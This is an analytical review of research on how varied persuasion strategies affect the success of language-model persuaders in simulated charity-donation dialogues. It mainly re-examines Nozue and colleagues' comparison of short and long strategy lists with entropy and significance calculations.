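# Strategy diversity and the persuasiveness of language models

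## What a persuasion strategy is and how variety is measured

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can act as a persuader. Its operator gives it a goal, such as winning a donation for a charity, and it converses with another party, called the persuadee. Persuasion strategies are ways of trying to persuade someone. Psychologists and marketers have named many of them, including the emotional appeal, the logical argument and the small first request, and researchers often list such strategies in the model's instructions. Some persuaders use one or two strategies for nearly everything they write, while others use many. Strategy diversity is how evenly a persuader spreads its choices across strategies.

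As far as the evidence goes, a more even spread of strategies does not by itself make people more willing to act. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) addressed this question most directly and found that more varied choice did not necessarily persuade better. In its main tests, explaining each strategy in the prompt instead of only naming it widened the model's choices but did not reliably win more agreement. The persuadees were also language models, so evidence from people matters a good deal.

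### Seven strategies

Much of this research draws on PersuasionForGood, a dataset of 1,017 typed conversations in which one paid online worker asks another to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, sorted the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations into ten strategies. Many automated persuaders built since then choose from those ten.

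The table defines seven strategies that recur in the literature. The donation lines are invented.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | Arouses a feeling, such as empathy or anger, that favours giving | "Imagine being eight years old and hearing shells fall every night." |
| Logical appeal | Offers reasons and evidence that the act will do good | "Small gifts add up: a hundred people giving $1 can supply a classroom." |
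| Credibility appeal | Points to credentials, a track record or outside sources | "The charity publishes its accounts, and you can check them yourself." |
| Foot in the door | Opens with a small request and follows it with a larger one | "Would you give ten cents? Then how about a dollar?" |
| Door in the face | Opens with a request that the persuadee will probably refuse, then retreats to the intended one | "Would you give your whole payment? Perhaps a tenth of it, then?" |
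| Reciprocity | Gives something first, so that the persuadee feels a debt | "Here is a free guide for parents; would you give something back?" |
| Guilt appeal | Draws attention to a gap between the persuadee's conduct and standards | "You spent more than this on coffee today." |

The boundaries between these strategies are loose. Wang and colleagues count guilt as one of four kinds of emotional appeal, alongside stories, empathy and anger. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, treat it as a strategy with its own literature. A single message can also combine strategies, for instance by citing statistics within a moving personal story, so *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) marks logical, emotional and credibility appeals separately as present or absent in each reply.

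Researchers also don't agree on a list of strategies. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses eight, including politeness, scarcity and commitment. Nozue and colleagues compare a short list, the ten strategies from PersuasionForGood, with a long list of 31 that they drew from social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory.

A strategy's label can differ from the technique it names, as with foot in the door. The technique is usually explained by commitment: someone who has freely taken a small step becomes more likely to take a bigger one. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, studies have not consistently replicated this. In the tests by Nozue and colleagues, a conversation ends as soon as the persuadee agrees to donate, so the larger request that should follow never comes, and the label refers only to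 a small request.

### How a prompted persuader chooses

*Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting a model that has its own goal in a conversation. Under standard prompting, the model receives the task background D and the conversation so far C, and writes a reply r. Under proactive prompting, it also receives a set of permitted moves A, and picks one move a before replying. Under the paper's own scheme, proactive chain-of-thought, the model writes a thought t, then picks a move and replies, which the paper denotes p(t, a, r | D, C, A).

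Nozue and colleagues use this scheme. At each turn, the model receives a prompt containing a description of the charity, the strategy list and the whole dialogue up to the persuadee's latest message. It first analyses the state of the conversation, then completes a fixed sentence with the name of the strategy it judges appropriate, and then writes one short sentence for the persuadee.

The count of strategies relies on labels that the persuader gives to its own sentences. In one failed dialogue, the model chose the foot-in-the-door strategy, asked "Why not start with $1?" and added that even this could change a child's future. In a later turn labeled emotional appeal, it asked the persuadee to imagine the same dollar bringing hope to a child in a war. The labels differ more than the sentences do, since both turns make a small request and appeal to the persuadee's feelings.

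A measure of variety also doesn't distinguish between having many strategies available and choosing well among them. Deng and colleagues had a March 2023 version of ChatGPT play a seller haggling over the price of an item, and human raters scored its persuasiveness from 0 to 2. It scored 1.24 with standard prompting, only 1.28 when given a list of moves to choose from, and 1.43 when it reasoned before choosing. When the researchers supplied the strategies from the reference dialogues, it scored 1.54. Models have improved enormously since then, so the size of the gap may no longer hold, but the experiment does separate the availability of strategies from the choice among them.

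Models use some persuasive techniques much more than others, even when they aren't given a list to choose from. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated conversations in which five models answered everyday questions from Reddit, and searched 7,657 of the models' turns for 40 persuasive techniques. They found 35 of them. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% of turns, and the next most common technique, framing, appeared in 34.3%. People used logical appeal in only 22.6% of popular replies to the same posts, and relied more than the models did on negative emotion and the testimony of non-experts.

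### Entropy, and what it leaves out

Those figures show why a count of strategies is a poor measure of variety: 35 techniques appear, and one of them dominates. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p log2 p,

where p is the share of turns that go to one strategy and the sum runs over all strategies. The unit is the bit. H is zero when every turn uses the same strategy, and it reaches its maximum, log2 k, when k strategies have equal shares.

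If a persuader uses four strategies equally, each has a share of 0.25 and contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so H is 2 bits. If the shares are instead 70, 10, 10 and 10%, the most used strategy contributes 0.7 × 0.515, or 0.36 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.33 bits, for a total of about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power H converts entropy into a number of strategies, which is 4 in the first case and about 2.6 in the second. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of measures that ecologists apply to species, uses this exponential form of entropy to measure diversity.

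A strategy that the persuader never picks has p = 0 and adds nothing to H, so H should be the same whether or not the calculation includes unused strategies. Yet for the long list with descriptions, Nozue and colleagues report 2.973 bits without the unused strategies and 0.181 with them. Applying Shannon's formula to their published shares gives a value close to 2.973, so the smaller figure must be on some other scale and should be left out of comparisons in bits.

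Entropy also depends on how finely the list divides strategies. The maximum is 3.32 bits for a list of ten strategies and 4.95 bits for a list of 31. The longer list separates "message strength" from logical appeal, while the shorter list has only logical appeal. If a fifth of a persuader's turns are logical arguments and the model divides them evenly between the two labels, entropy rises by 0.2 bits even though the conversation is the same.

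A more serious problem is that Nozue and colleagues pool the turns from all their conversations. Suppose persuader A uses four strategies equally in every conversation, while persuader B uses only one strategy in each conversation but uses each of the four in a quarter of its conversations, all of equal length. Both have a pooled entropy of 2 bits. Within a single conversation, A's entropy is still 2 bits, but B's is zero because the listener hears only one kind of appeal.

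Ecologists have the same problem with a landscape that is rich in species although each field holds only one, and *How to partition diversity* (2014) works out how to divide the total between the parts. For strategies S and conversations C the division is

H(S) = H(S | C) + I(S; C).

The term H(S | C) is the average entropy within a conversation, with longer conversations counting more. The mutual information, I(S; C), is how much knowing the conversation reduces uncertainty about the strategy. Their sum is 2 + 0 for A and 0 + 2 for B. The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues shows some variety between conversations, as in B. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, but the mix of techniques changed little with how the simulated user replied.

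When success ends the conversation, pooled entropy also disproportionately reflects the persuader's behaviour in failed conversations. The simulated dialogues of Nozue and colleagues stop at agreement and otherwise run to ten turns, so each failure contributes at least as many turns as a success, and usually more.

Variety can also be measured within a single message. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, had models score arguments from 1 to 10 on each of six strategies. They then fed those scores, with their average, variance and entropy, to a small neural network that predicted which of two arguments had changed a reader's mind. A persuader that used the same broad mix of strategies in every message would have high entropy but no variation from turn to turn.

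### Why variety might help or hurt

Different people are persuaded by different things, which is the plainest reason to expect variety to help. In PersuasionForGood, Wang and colleagues found no overall effect of emotional appeals on whether people donated, but a positive effect among more extroverted people. This result is fragile because it comes from 252 people and the analysis pairs ten strategies with five personality traits. In fifty such tests, two or three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the finding.

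The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, could explain why varied strategies might help. It describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, and any change in attitude tends to last. On the peripheral route, they respond to simpler cues, such as a feeling or the speaker's standing, and their attitudes change faster. The route a person takes depends on their motivation and ability to think the message through. Nozue and colleagues place logical appeals on the central route and emotional appeals on the peripheral one. A persuader that cannot tell which route a person will take therefore has some reason to try both kinds of appeal.

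They also report that many of their failed dialogues used only emotional appeals and foot in the door. This is suggestive at best, because every version of their persuader relied heavily on those two strategies, so the strategies would appear in most failures even if they did no harm.

However, changing approach can make a conversation less coherent. When Deng and colleagues told ChatGPT to steer a chat towards a target topic, it usually reached the topic within about three turns. With standard prompting and an easy target, raters gave its dialogues 0.97 out of 2 for coherence, compared with 1.42 for an older specialised system. The task involved changing the subject rather than the persuasive appeal, so it is only an analogy for persuasion.

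Using several different appeals in a row may also make people notice the pressure. People who feel pushed can resist to protect their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. The clearest evidence of this risk comes from research on guilt appeals. Across 26 studies, Peng and colleagues found that guilt appeals had a small average effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They cite experiments suggesting that an added demand, such as a request for a donation, could make people feel coerced. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* (Graton and Mailliez, 2019) also describes guilt messages that backfire.

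The people who rated the realism of Nozue and colleagues' dialogues similarly complained that the persuader imposed suggestions without enough empathy. They also disliked that it repeated similar expressions, a problem that more variety might fix.

Variety can also reduce persuasiveness through displacement, because a conversation has few turns and each one used for a weak appeal can't be used for a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation lasts up to eight turns, that an emotional appeal has a 20% chance of winning anyone's agreement each time, and that other appeals never work. A persuader that uses only emotional appeals succeeds in 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%, of conversations. One that rotates evenly through four strategies, including the emotional appeal, gets two useful turns and succeeds in 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%.

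Now suppose each of the four appeals is right for a different quarter of the population. The persuader that uses only emotional appeals drops to 21%, while the one that rotates stays at 36%. A persuader that could tell at the start which appeal suits the person would be back at 83%. It would use only one strategy in each conversation, but over many conversations it would use all four about as evenly as the rotating persuader does.

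Real conversations are more complicated than these calculations, since an appeal may lose its effect with repetition or make the next one more effective. But the calculations show what the disagreement is about. Whether variety helps depends on how much people differ and how well the persuader can judge those differences, and pooled entropy doesn't measure either.

### Attitude, willingness, promise and act

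Studies of persuasion also differ in whether they count an attitude, stated willingness, a promise or an act as success. An attitude is a person's opinion of a cause or a claim. Stated willingness, which psychologists call intention, is how ready the person says they are to act on it. A promise is an agreement made in the conversation to do a particular thing, such as giving a dollar. The act is actually doing it, in this case giving the dollar.

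Attitudes, intentions and behaviour are only loosely related. *Charitable donations and the theory of planned behaviour* (White, Starfelt Sutton and Zhao, 2023) combined 117 samples of people deciding whether to give blood, organs, time or money. Attitude correlated with intention at 0.507 and intention with later behaviour at 0.424, but attitude correlated with behaviour at only 0.205, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. These correlations describe differences between people rather than the effects of persuading them. Even so, a persuader could considerably improve people's opinion of a charity while raising its income only a little.

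People also don't always keep their promises to donate. After each PersuasionForGood conversation, participants privately entered the amount they would really give. Of the 236 persuadees who had agreed to donate, 88 gave nothing (37%, although the paper prints 43%), 22 gave less than they had said and 7 gave more. The success rate that Nozue and colleagues report is also based on promises, made by simulated persuadees who could not actually donate.

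## Simulated listeners: ten strategies against thirty-one

When Nozue and colleagues let a persuader choose from 31 named strategies instead of ten, its success rate with simulated persuadees rose from 0.760 to 0.830. The conversations were in Japanese, with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both sides. Nearly all of the improvement came from persuadees who started out undecided or unwilling. It is hard to tell whether the number of strategies caused the improvement, because the longer list also changed which strategies the persuader could choose.

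### How the simulation works

Nozue and colleagues first presented this work at a language-processing conference in November 2025. They based their simulated persuadees on real people from the PersuasionForGood data, which include each participant's age, sex, income, religion and other attributes, and scores for personality and decision-making style. The researchers took 300 persuadees' profiles, kept only the highest-scoring personality trait and decision style in each, and had a language model turn each profile into a short description. GPT-4o then played the person described.

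The prompt also sets the persuadee's initial willingness to donate at one of five levels: very keen, keen, undecided, initially reluctant or explicit non-donor. It tells the persuadee to stay in character, pretend to know little about Save the Children, and donate if convinced. At first the researchers also told persuadees to resist, but they dropped that instruction because it made the replies biased and repetitive.

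Persuader and persuadee then exchange single short sentences for up to ten turns. After each turn, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, reads the persona and the dialogue and answers a question about donating in the persuadee's place. It answers ten times, each time picking one of five labels: donation, positive reaction, neutral, negative reaction or no donation. If most of the answers are "donation", the conversation ends as a success, so success is judged by the smaller model's answers rather than by a promise the persuadee wrote.

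The scale and the ten repetitions come from Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, who used them for a different purpose. Their persuader looked ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue. To estimate how promising each continuation was, they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1.1, which makes a model's answers vary, and converted them to a score between −1 and 1. Nozue and colleagues set the temperature to 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so their ten ratings carry little more information than one.

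*Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), on which these simulated persuadees were based, counted any positive answer as a success instead of requiring an explicit intention to donate. Despite this looser rule, its plain persuader succeeded in only 9% of conversations, compared with 55% for the plain persuader of Nozue and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used the older GPT-3.5 and told persuadees to resist, for example by doubting the charity or saying they lacked money. Success rates from simulations depend so much on such choices that they are mainly useful for comparisons within one set-up.

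The gap between no list and the short list may come partly from reasoning and not only from the strategies, because the persuaders with lists analyse the conversation before replying and the persuader with no list doesn't. The persuader with no list wrote about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, while the one with the short list wrote about 157, most of them reasoning that the persuadee never saw. Comparing the short list with the long one is fairer, since both persuaders reason first.

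### The longer list

Nozue and colleagues built the long list because the ten strategies from PersuasionForGood leave out many techniques that psychologists and salespeople know well. They took reciprocity and door in the face from social psychology, and framing (presenting the same outcome as a gain or as an avoided loss) from behavioural economics. They also added scarcity and time pressure. They drafted the list, which has seven groups, with help from language models, including OpenAI's o1 pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

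| Group | Strategies with a counterpart on the short list | Strategies the long list adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Questions about the charity, the donation task and the persuadee's own experience | None |
| Route to persuasion | Logical appeal, detailed information, emotional appeal, personal demonstration | Message strength, heuristic cues, metacognitive approach |
| Trust and credibility | Credibility appeal | Authority, social proof, consistency |
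| Concrete action | Foot in the door | Door in the face, reciprocity, mutual concession, shared engagement |
| Presentation | None | Framing, contrast, managing cognitive load, repetition or summary, scarcity, time pressure |
| Personal relevance | Personal story | Personal relevance, ability support |
| Follow-up | None | Feedback and thanks, ongoing trust building, continuous communication |

The persuader gains less choice from having 31 strategies than the count suggests. "Heuristic cues" covers appeals to authority and popularity, which are also listed separately. In both "personal demonstration" and "shared engagement", the persuader mentions that it takes part too. Newsletters and progress updates, which belong to the follow-up group, have little use in a conversation of at most ten turns.

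Some strategies on both lists are also poorly suited to a chatbot. Yu and colleagues therefore built their own system without personal stories or self-modeling, in which the persuader offers to donate as an example.

### Success by starting willingness

The table gives success rates for the Japanese conversations, with both lists as names only.

| Starting willingness | Persuadees | No list | Short list | Long list |
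|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very keen | 73 | 0.959 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Keen | 56 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Undecided | 56 | 0.446 | 0.804 | 0.893 |
| Initially reluctant | 53 | 0.245 | 0.642 | 0.774 |
| Explicit non-donor | 62 | 0.081 | 0.339 | 0.468 |
| All | 300 | 0.553 | 0.760 | 0.830 |

The keen persuadees agree almost regardless of what the persuader does, as expected given that the prompt describes the keenest as strongly intending to donate. They make up 43% of the sample, and one persuader can hardly do better than another with them. The long list produced 21 more successes than the short list, 15 of them among the reluctant persuadees and the explicit non-donors.

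The long list probably did better overall in this simulation, but the numbers are small, and the size of its advantage with any one group is very uncertain. Treating the two sets of 300 conversations as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 percentage points for the overall gain of 7 points. Among explicit non-donors, successes rose from 21 to 29, a gain of 13 points with an interval of about −4 to 30.

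Conversations averaged 5.7 turns with the long list and 6.3 with the short list. The difference largely reflects the long list's higher success rate, because a failed conversation counts as ten turns. In successful conversations alone, the averages are 4.8 and 5.1.

Nozue and colleagues also looked at which strategies came just before a rise in willingness, using the long list with descriptions. For reluctant persuadees, these were mainly credibility appeals, questions about whether they knew the charity, and appeals to consistency with their past choices or values. For explicit non-donors, foot in the door and emotional appeals brought limited improvements. The persuader chose when to use each strategy, so timing could explain part of the pattern. For example, a question about whether someone has heard of the charity naturally comes early, when willingness still has plenty of room to rise.

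The explicit non-donors were still by far the hardest group to persuade. With this version of the persuader, 25 of the 62 ended where they started, compared with 2 of the 53 reluctant persuadees. Foot in the door also worked on people already inclined to give, but Nozue and colleagues point out that asking them for a small sum may mean missing out on a larger one. The success rate doesn't reflect that loss because it counts a $1 donation the same as a $100 one.

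The system's success with unwilling persuadees encourages the researchers, but they also call it "a cause for concern" because the same techniques could serve manipulative marketing. They argue that effectiveness doesn't justify using such a system. They worry most about emotional appeals and time pressure because these can cause anxiety. In future work, they plan to add a detector that flags such strategies when they put too much stress on the persuadee or target vulnerable people, and to have a human operator approve each message in sensitive settings.

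### Movement in failed conversations

A persuader might make someone more favourable without winning a donation. To capture this, Nozue and colleagues define average intention improvement as

AII = (1/N) Σ (initial level − final level),

where the sum runs over the N failed conversations and the levels run from 1, most willing, to 5, least willing. A persuadee who moves from reluctant (4) to neutral (3) contributes 1.

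By this measure the long list by name did worst, scoring 0.216 compared with 0.417 for the short list and 0.261 for no list. The ranking is misleading because each persuader's score is averaged over its own failures, which numbered 134 with no list, 72 with the short list and 51 with the long one. A better persuader may score lower because only the most stubborn persuadees are left in its average.

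When the same average is calculated from the published counts for all 300 conversations, including the successes, willingness improves by 0.66 levels with no list, 1.21 with the short list and 1.35 with the long list. This puts the three conditions back in the order of their success rates. The calculation still treats the steps between levels as equal, and it compares a starting level that the researchers assigned with a final level that a model judged.

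The most striking AII figure in the study is 1.100, for reluctant persuadees facing the long list with descriptions, and it is based on ten conversations. Three persuadees moved two levels to a positive reaction, five moved one level to a neutral reaction, and two did not change, so the average is (3 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 10. The corresponding figure for the long list by name is 0.417, from twelve failures. Over all 53 reluctant persuadees, the averages are 2.64 and 2.42, a far smaller difference.

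### Human readers

Nozue and colleagues also asked two human annotators to compare 300 pairs of dialogues each. The annotators preferred the persuader with the long list in 72.5% of judgments and the one with the short list in 18.7%, and called the rest ties. Only the long list had descriptions in this test, so the preference could reflect the descriptions, the extra strategies or both.

The annotators came from Tohoku University and the company PKSHA Technology, where most of the researchers work. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.375. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If both annotators gave each verdict at the overall rates, they would agree on about 57% of pairs by chance, and the reported kappa implies that they agreed on about 73%.

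More importantly, the annotators read the dialogues, and nobody tried to persuade them. Judging that an argument would work on someone is different from giving money because of it. Their preference also looks large compared with the difference in simulated success rates, which were 0.833 and 0.760 for the same two persuaders. The annotators rated the realism of the long-list dialogues at 3.73 out of 5 on average.

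In the study by Yu and colleagues, 111 online workers each talked directly with one of three versions of a ChatGPT persuader and then rated it. The version that followed rules written by experts scored highest for using diverse strategies (3.98 out of 5) and scored 4.11 for being convincing. The version that simulated possible continuations before choosing scored about the same for diversity (3.95) but higher for being convincing (4.38). This is weak evidence, because only 35 to 40 people rated each version and the study used ratings instead of donations, but it gives no sign that the most varied persuader is the most convincing.

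### A thousand other scenarios

Nozue and colleagues also tested their persuader outside charity, on the DailyPersuasion dataset. *Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset, which covers 13,000 scenarios in 35 domains, such as persuading a stressed roommate to cook. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, strategies and dialogues. Annotators checked 100 of the scenarios for Jin and colleagues and judged 81% reasonable.

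Nozue and colleagues drew 1,000 scenarios, took one dialogue from each and cut it off at a random point. Each persuader wrote the next reply, and OpenAI's o3 model judged which reply was better. The order of the replies can badly bias judges of this kind. Yu and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when shown two identical replies, chose the first 95% of the time. Nozue and colleagues therefore had o3 judge every pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

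The persuader given the long list with descriptions beat the one with no list in 54.4% of scenarios and lost in 15.2%. Its lead over the persuader with the short list was much narrower, with 35.1% wins, 39.2% ties and 25.7% losses. Over 1,000 scenarios, even this smaller lead is unlikely to be chance. But o3 was judging general quality, including relevance and factual correctness, and had no persuadee's decision on which to base its judgments.

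The long list did badly when the persuader had to open the conversation. In those 174 scenarios, it lost to the short list 47.7% of the time and won 24.1%. The persuader with the long list almost always opened with a question, while the one with the short list began persuading at once. In one scenario, the aim was to talk a woman's friends into a karaoke night for her birthday. The long-list persuader asked what she would enjoy most, but the judge preferred the short-list persuader, who said that the woman loved singing and would feel celebrated.

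On later turns, the long list won 37% of comparisons and lost 21%. The weak openings may be partly due to the test format. Asking a question uses a turn to get information that helps later, but a judge who sees only one reply can't see that benefit. In a donation conversation of up to ten turns, the persuader has time to use the answer.

### More strategies or different ones

In the Japanese donation dialogues, the persuader with the long list used strategies absent from the short list in only about 14% of its turns. These were mostly time pressure and social proof (pointing out that many other people have already given). Because it used the added strategies so rarely, the wider choice may not be what helped.

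The larger changes involved strategies that appear on both lists. Emotional appeals fell from 48.8% of turns to 28.2%, and questions about the persuadee's own experience rose from 0.1% to 17.1%. The persuader may have done better because it asked more personal questions or because it relied less on emotion, and it could do either without a list of 31 strategies. In the English conversations, giving the persuader the long list by name increased neither personal questions nor the success rate. This is consistent with personal questions being the cause but doesn't prove it.

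The DailyPersuasion results also provide little evidence that the added strategies help. In the 327 scenarios where the persuader used one of them, it beat the short list 35.2% of the time and lost 29.4%, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Nozue and colleagues read this as a sign that the added strategies contribute to success. But the overall totals imply that the persuader had a larger lead in the other 673 scenarios, where it used strategies with counterparts on the short list, winning about 35% and losing about 24%. The two groups of scenarios may differ in other ways, since the persuader chose when to use each strategy.

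When only one short list is compared with one long list, a single useful strategy, or even a change in the order of the names, could account for the whole difference. A cleaner experiment would compare many lists of ten with many lists of twenty, all drawn at random from the 31 strategies. If success rose with length regardless of which strategies the lists contained, that would show that the number of options itself matters.

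Matching strategies to the person may matter more than the number of strategies available. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to choose strategies by trial and error against 40 simulated persuadees with different personas. Its success rate was 0.553, compared with 0.183 for an untrained persuader that reasoned and picked from a list. Compared with the untrained persuader, it used more similar sequences of strategies for persuadees with similar personas, and its sequences differed more between personas. When the researchers trained it against a single persuadee with no persona, its success rate was 0.440. Training against varied persuadees therefore seems to have helped, although training against just one produced most of the gain over the untrained persuader.

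## Simulated listeners: naming strategies or explaining them

Explaining the strategies in the prompt usually made the persuader's choices more varied, but did not reliably make the persuader more successful. Nozue and colleagues tested both lists in Japanese and English, with and without a description of each strategy. In Japanese, the descriptions lowered the short list's success rate from 0.760 to 0.707 and hardly changed the long list's. In English, they again lowered the short list's rate but raised the long list's from 0.510 to 0.603, even though the persuader's choices became no more varied.

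The researchers concluded from the Japanese results that more diverse strategy selection "does not necessarily improve persuasive efficacy". The English results, which they report in an appendix, are better evidence for this.

### How descriptions changed the choices

The short list's descriptions are definitions that Wang and colleagues wrote so that research assistants could label the PersuasionForGood conversations. A logical appeal, for example, "refers to the use of reasoning and evidence to convince others". The long list's descriptions, which language models helped to draft, are instructions, such as "Use data, facts, and clear evidence."

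The table gives the percentage of turns that went to six strategies in the Japanese conversations.

| Strategy | Short list, by name | Short list, with descriptions | Long list, by name | Long list, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 48.8 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 24.7 |
| Foot in the door | 22.1 | 14.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Credibility appeal | 6.3 | 18.9 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Logical appeal | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
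| Question about the charity | 0.6 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Question about personal experience | 0.1 | 0.4 | 17.1 | 0.0 |

With the short list, emotional appeals fell from nearly half of all turns to 28.1%, while questions about the charity rose from 0.6% to 15.1%. The persuader may have neglected these questions because of their name. PersuasionForGood calls them source-related inquiries, and only the definition explains that the "source" is the charity and that the strategy is to ask whether someone has heard of it.

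When the long list included descriptions, the persuader stopped asking about the persuadee's own experience, and questions about the charity went from zero to 16.8% of turns. It asked almost exactly one question of the relevant kind per conversation (293 personal questions with names alone and 305 charity questions with descriptions, each over 300 conversations), so it probably opened with a question in both conditions. Logical appeals also rose, from 3.1% to 12.7%, mostly replacing detailed information, social proof and time pressure.

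This swap suggests that personal questions don't explain why the long list did better than the short one. When the strategies were only named, the long list had produced many more personal questions and more success, but with descriptions those questions disappeared and its success rate stayed at 0.83. Questions about the charity are unlikely to have replaced them as the cause, because the short list with descriptions produced about as many and did worse. They also elicit very little information in this simulation, since the prompt tells every persuadee to pretend to know little about Save the Children.

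Descriptions have a similar influence when models choose software tools from a list. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five recent models several tools that did the same job and changed one feature at a time. Of their 30 estimates of the effect of a fuller description, 21 differed clearly from zero, all of them positive. Changing the names had weaker and less consistent effects. Nozue and colleagues, by contrast, described every strategy on the list, so a description could raise a strategy's share only if it helped that strategy more than the other descriptions helped theirs. This would favour strategies with obscure names.

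The direction of the effect is hard to predict, though. In *BiasBusters* (2025), another study of tool choice, swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in one group of tools but had only a modest effect in another. The effect of a definition on the persuader also varied with the language of its replies, even though its prompts were always in English. The definition that made it ask about the charity in Japanese did not do so in English. With the short list, these questions made up 0.2% of English turns when strategies were only named and 0.1% when they were also described. Questions about what the persuadee thought of the charity or of donating rose instead, from 0.2% to 6.4%.

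### Entropy and success side by side

The next table shows the entropy of the pooled choices and the number of successes. For English, a success is a persuadee who ended at the highest level of willingness.

| Language | Strategy list | Entropy (bits) | Successes out of 300 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Short, by name | 2.167 | 228 | 0.760 |
| Japanese | Short, with descriptions | 2.738 | 212 | 0.707 |
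| Japanese | Long, by name | 2.871 | 249 | 0.830 |
| Japanese | Long, with descriptions | 2.973 | 250 | 0.833 |
| English | Short, by name | 2.647 | 154 | 0.513 |
| English | Short, with descriptions | 2.814 | 131 | 0.437 |
| English | Long, by name | 3.202 | 153 | 0.510 |
| English | Long, with descriptions | 3.202 | 181 | 0.603 |

The Japanese results are consistent with the idea that variety helps, since the two most varied persuaders were also the two most successful. The English results are much harder to reconcile with it. When persuaders were given only the names of strategies, the long list produced over 0.5 bits more entropy than the short list, but led to 153 agreements compared with 154 for the short list. Adding descriptions to the long list led to 28 more agreements without changing the entropy.

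A longer list can inflate entropy by splitting one kind of appeal between several labels, but that explains only a little of the gap in English. Counting "message strength" as a logical appeal and social proof as a credibility appeal lowers the long list's entropy from 3.2 to about 3.0 bits, still well above the short list's 2.647. The persuader did vary its approach more, using strategies absent from the short list in about 24% of its turns, but this did not make it more persuasive.

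With the long list in English, the persuader's mix of strategies also changed considerably, even though its entropy did not. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, so it stays the same if two strategies swap shares. About 35% of the persuader's turns would need a different label to turn one set of shares into the other. Social proof, time pressure and detailed information almost disappeared, while logical appeals rose from 5.4% to 17.6% and questions about the charity from zero to 13.1%.

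Even the shares of the main strategies would not have been enough to predict success. When given descriptions of the strategies, the two English persuaders used emotional appeals equally often (16.5% of turns) and foot in the door almost equally often (23.4% with the short list and 23.3% with the long one). Logical appeals made up 16.2% of turns with the short list and 17.6% with the long one. Yet the persuader with the short list won 131 agreements, the same number as the persuader with no list, while the one with the long list won 181.

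Nozue and colleagues infer that the persuader used the long list less diversely than the short one. But they base this on the entropies that include unused strategies, and the long list's figures for that measure (0.194 and 0.181 in Japanese, 0.149 and 0.154 in English) can't be in bits.

The intended point may have been how much of the available variety the persuader used, which is better measured by dividing each entropy by the maximum for its list. In Japanese, entropy for the short list was 65% of its maximum when strategies were given by name and 82% with descriptions, while for the long list it was 58% and 60%. The persuader therefore used the long list less evenly relative to its length, although its choices from that list were more varied in absolute terms.

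### How firm the differences are

The published counts are enough for a rough test of whether descriptions made a difference. Treating two sets of 300 conversations as independent samples, with success rates p1 and p2 and an average of p, the statistic is

z = (p1 − p2) / √(2p(1 − p) / 300).

The z score is the difference divided by its standard error. If there were no real difference, it would fall outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty. For the Japanese short list, a drop of 0.053 with a standard error of 0.036 gives a z score of about 1.5 in size, so the drop could easily be chance.

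This test ignores how willing persuadees were to donate at the start. That accounts for much of the variation in success, because very keen persuadees nearly always agree and explicit non-donors seldom do. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test removes that variation by comparing the persuaders separately at each starting level and then combining the differences. The table gives both results, calculated from the counts that Nozue and colleagues published.

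| Effect of adding descriptions | Change in successes | z, simple test | z, by starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, short list | −16 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Japanese, long list | +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| English, short list | −23 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| English, long list | +28 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With four comparisons, a cautious reader would ask for a z of about 2.5 instead of 1.96. In the finer test, both English results pass that threshold and neither Japanese result does. Nozue and colleagues based their main conclusion on the Japanese short list, where more varied choices went with a lower success rate. That drop is weak evidence on its own, but the English short list shows the same pattern more clearly.

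The results also hold for the average improvement in willingness to donate across all 300 persuadees, not just for the number who agreed. With the short list, willingness improved less when the list included descriptions (1.03 levels compared with 1.21 in Japanese, and 0.47 compared with 0.57 in English). With the long list, it improved more when descriptions were included (1.43 levels compared with 1.35 in Japanese, and 0.78 compared with 0.58 in English).

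The best-supported finding is that descriptions affected the two lists differently. In English, they lowered the short list's result by 7.7 percentage points and raised the long list's by 9.3, a difference of 17 points, or about three standard errors. In Japanese, the difference was in the same direction but only 5.7 points, or 1.2 standard errors. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether explaining strategies helps in general.

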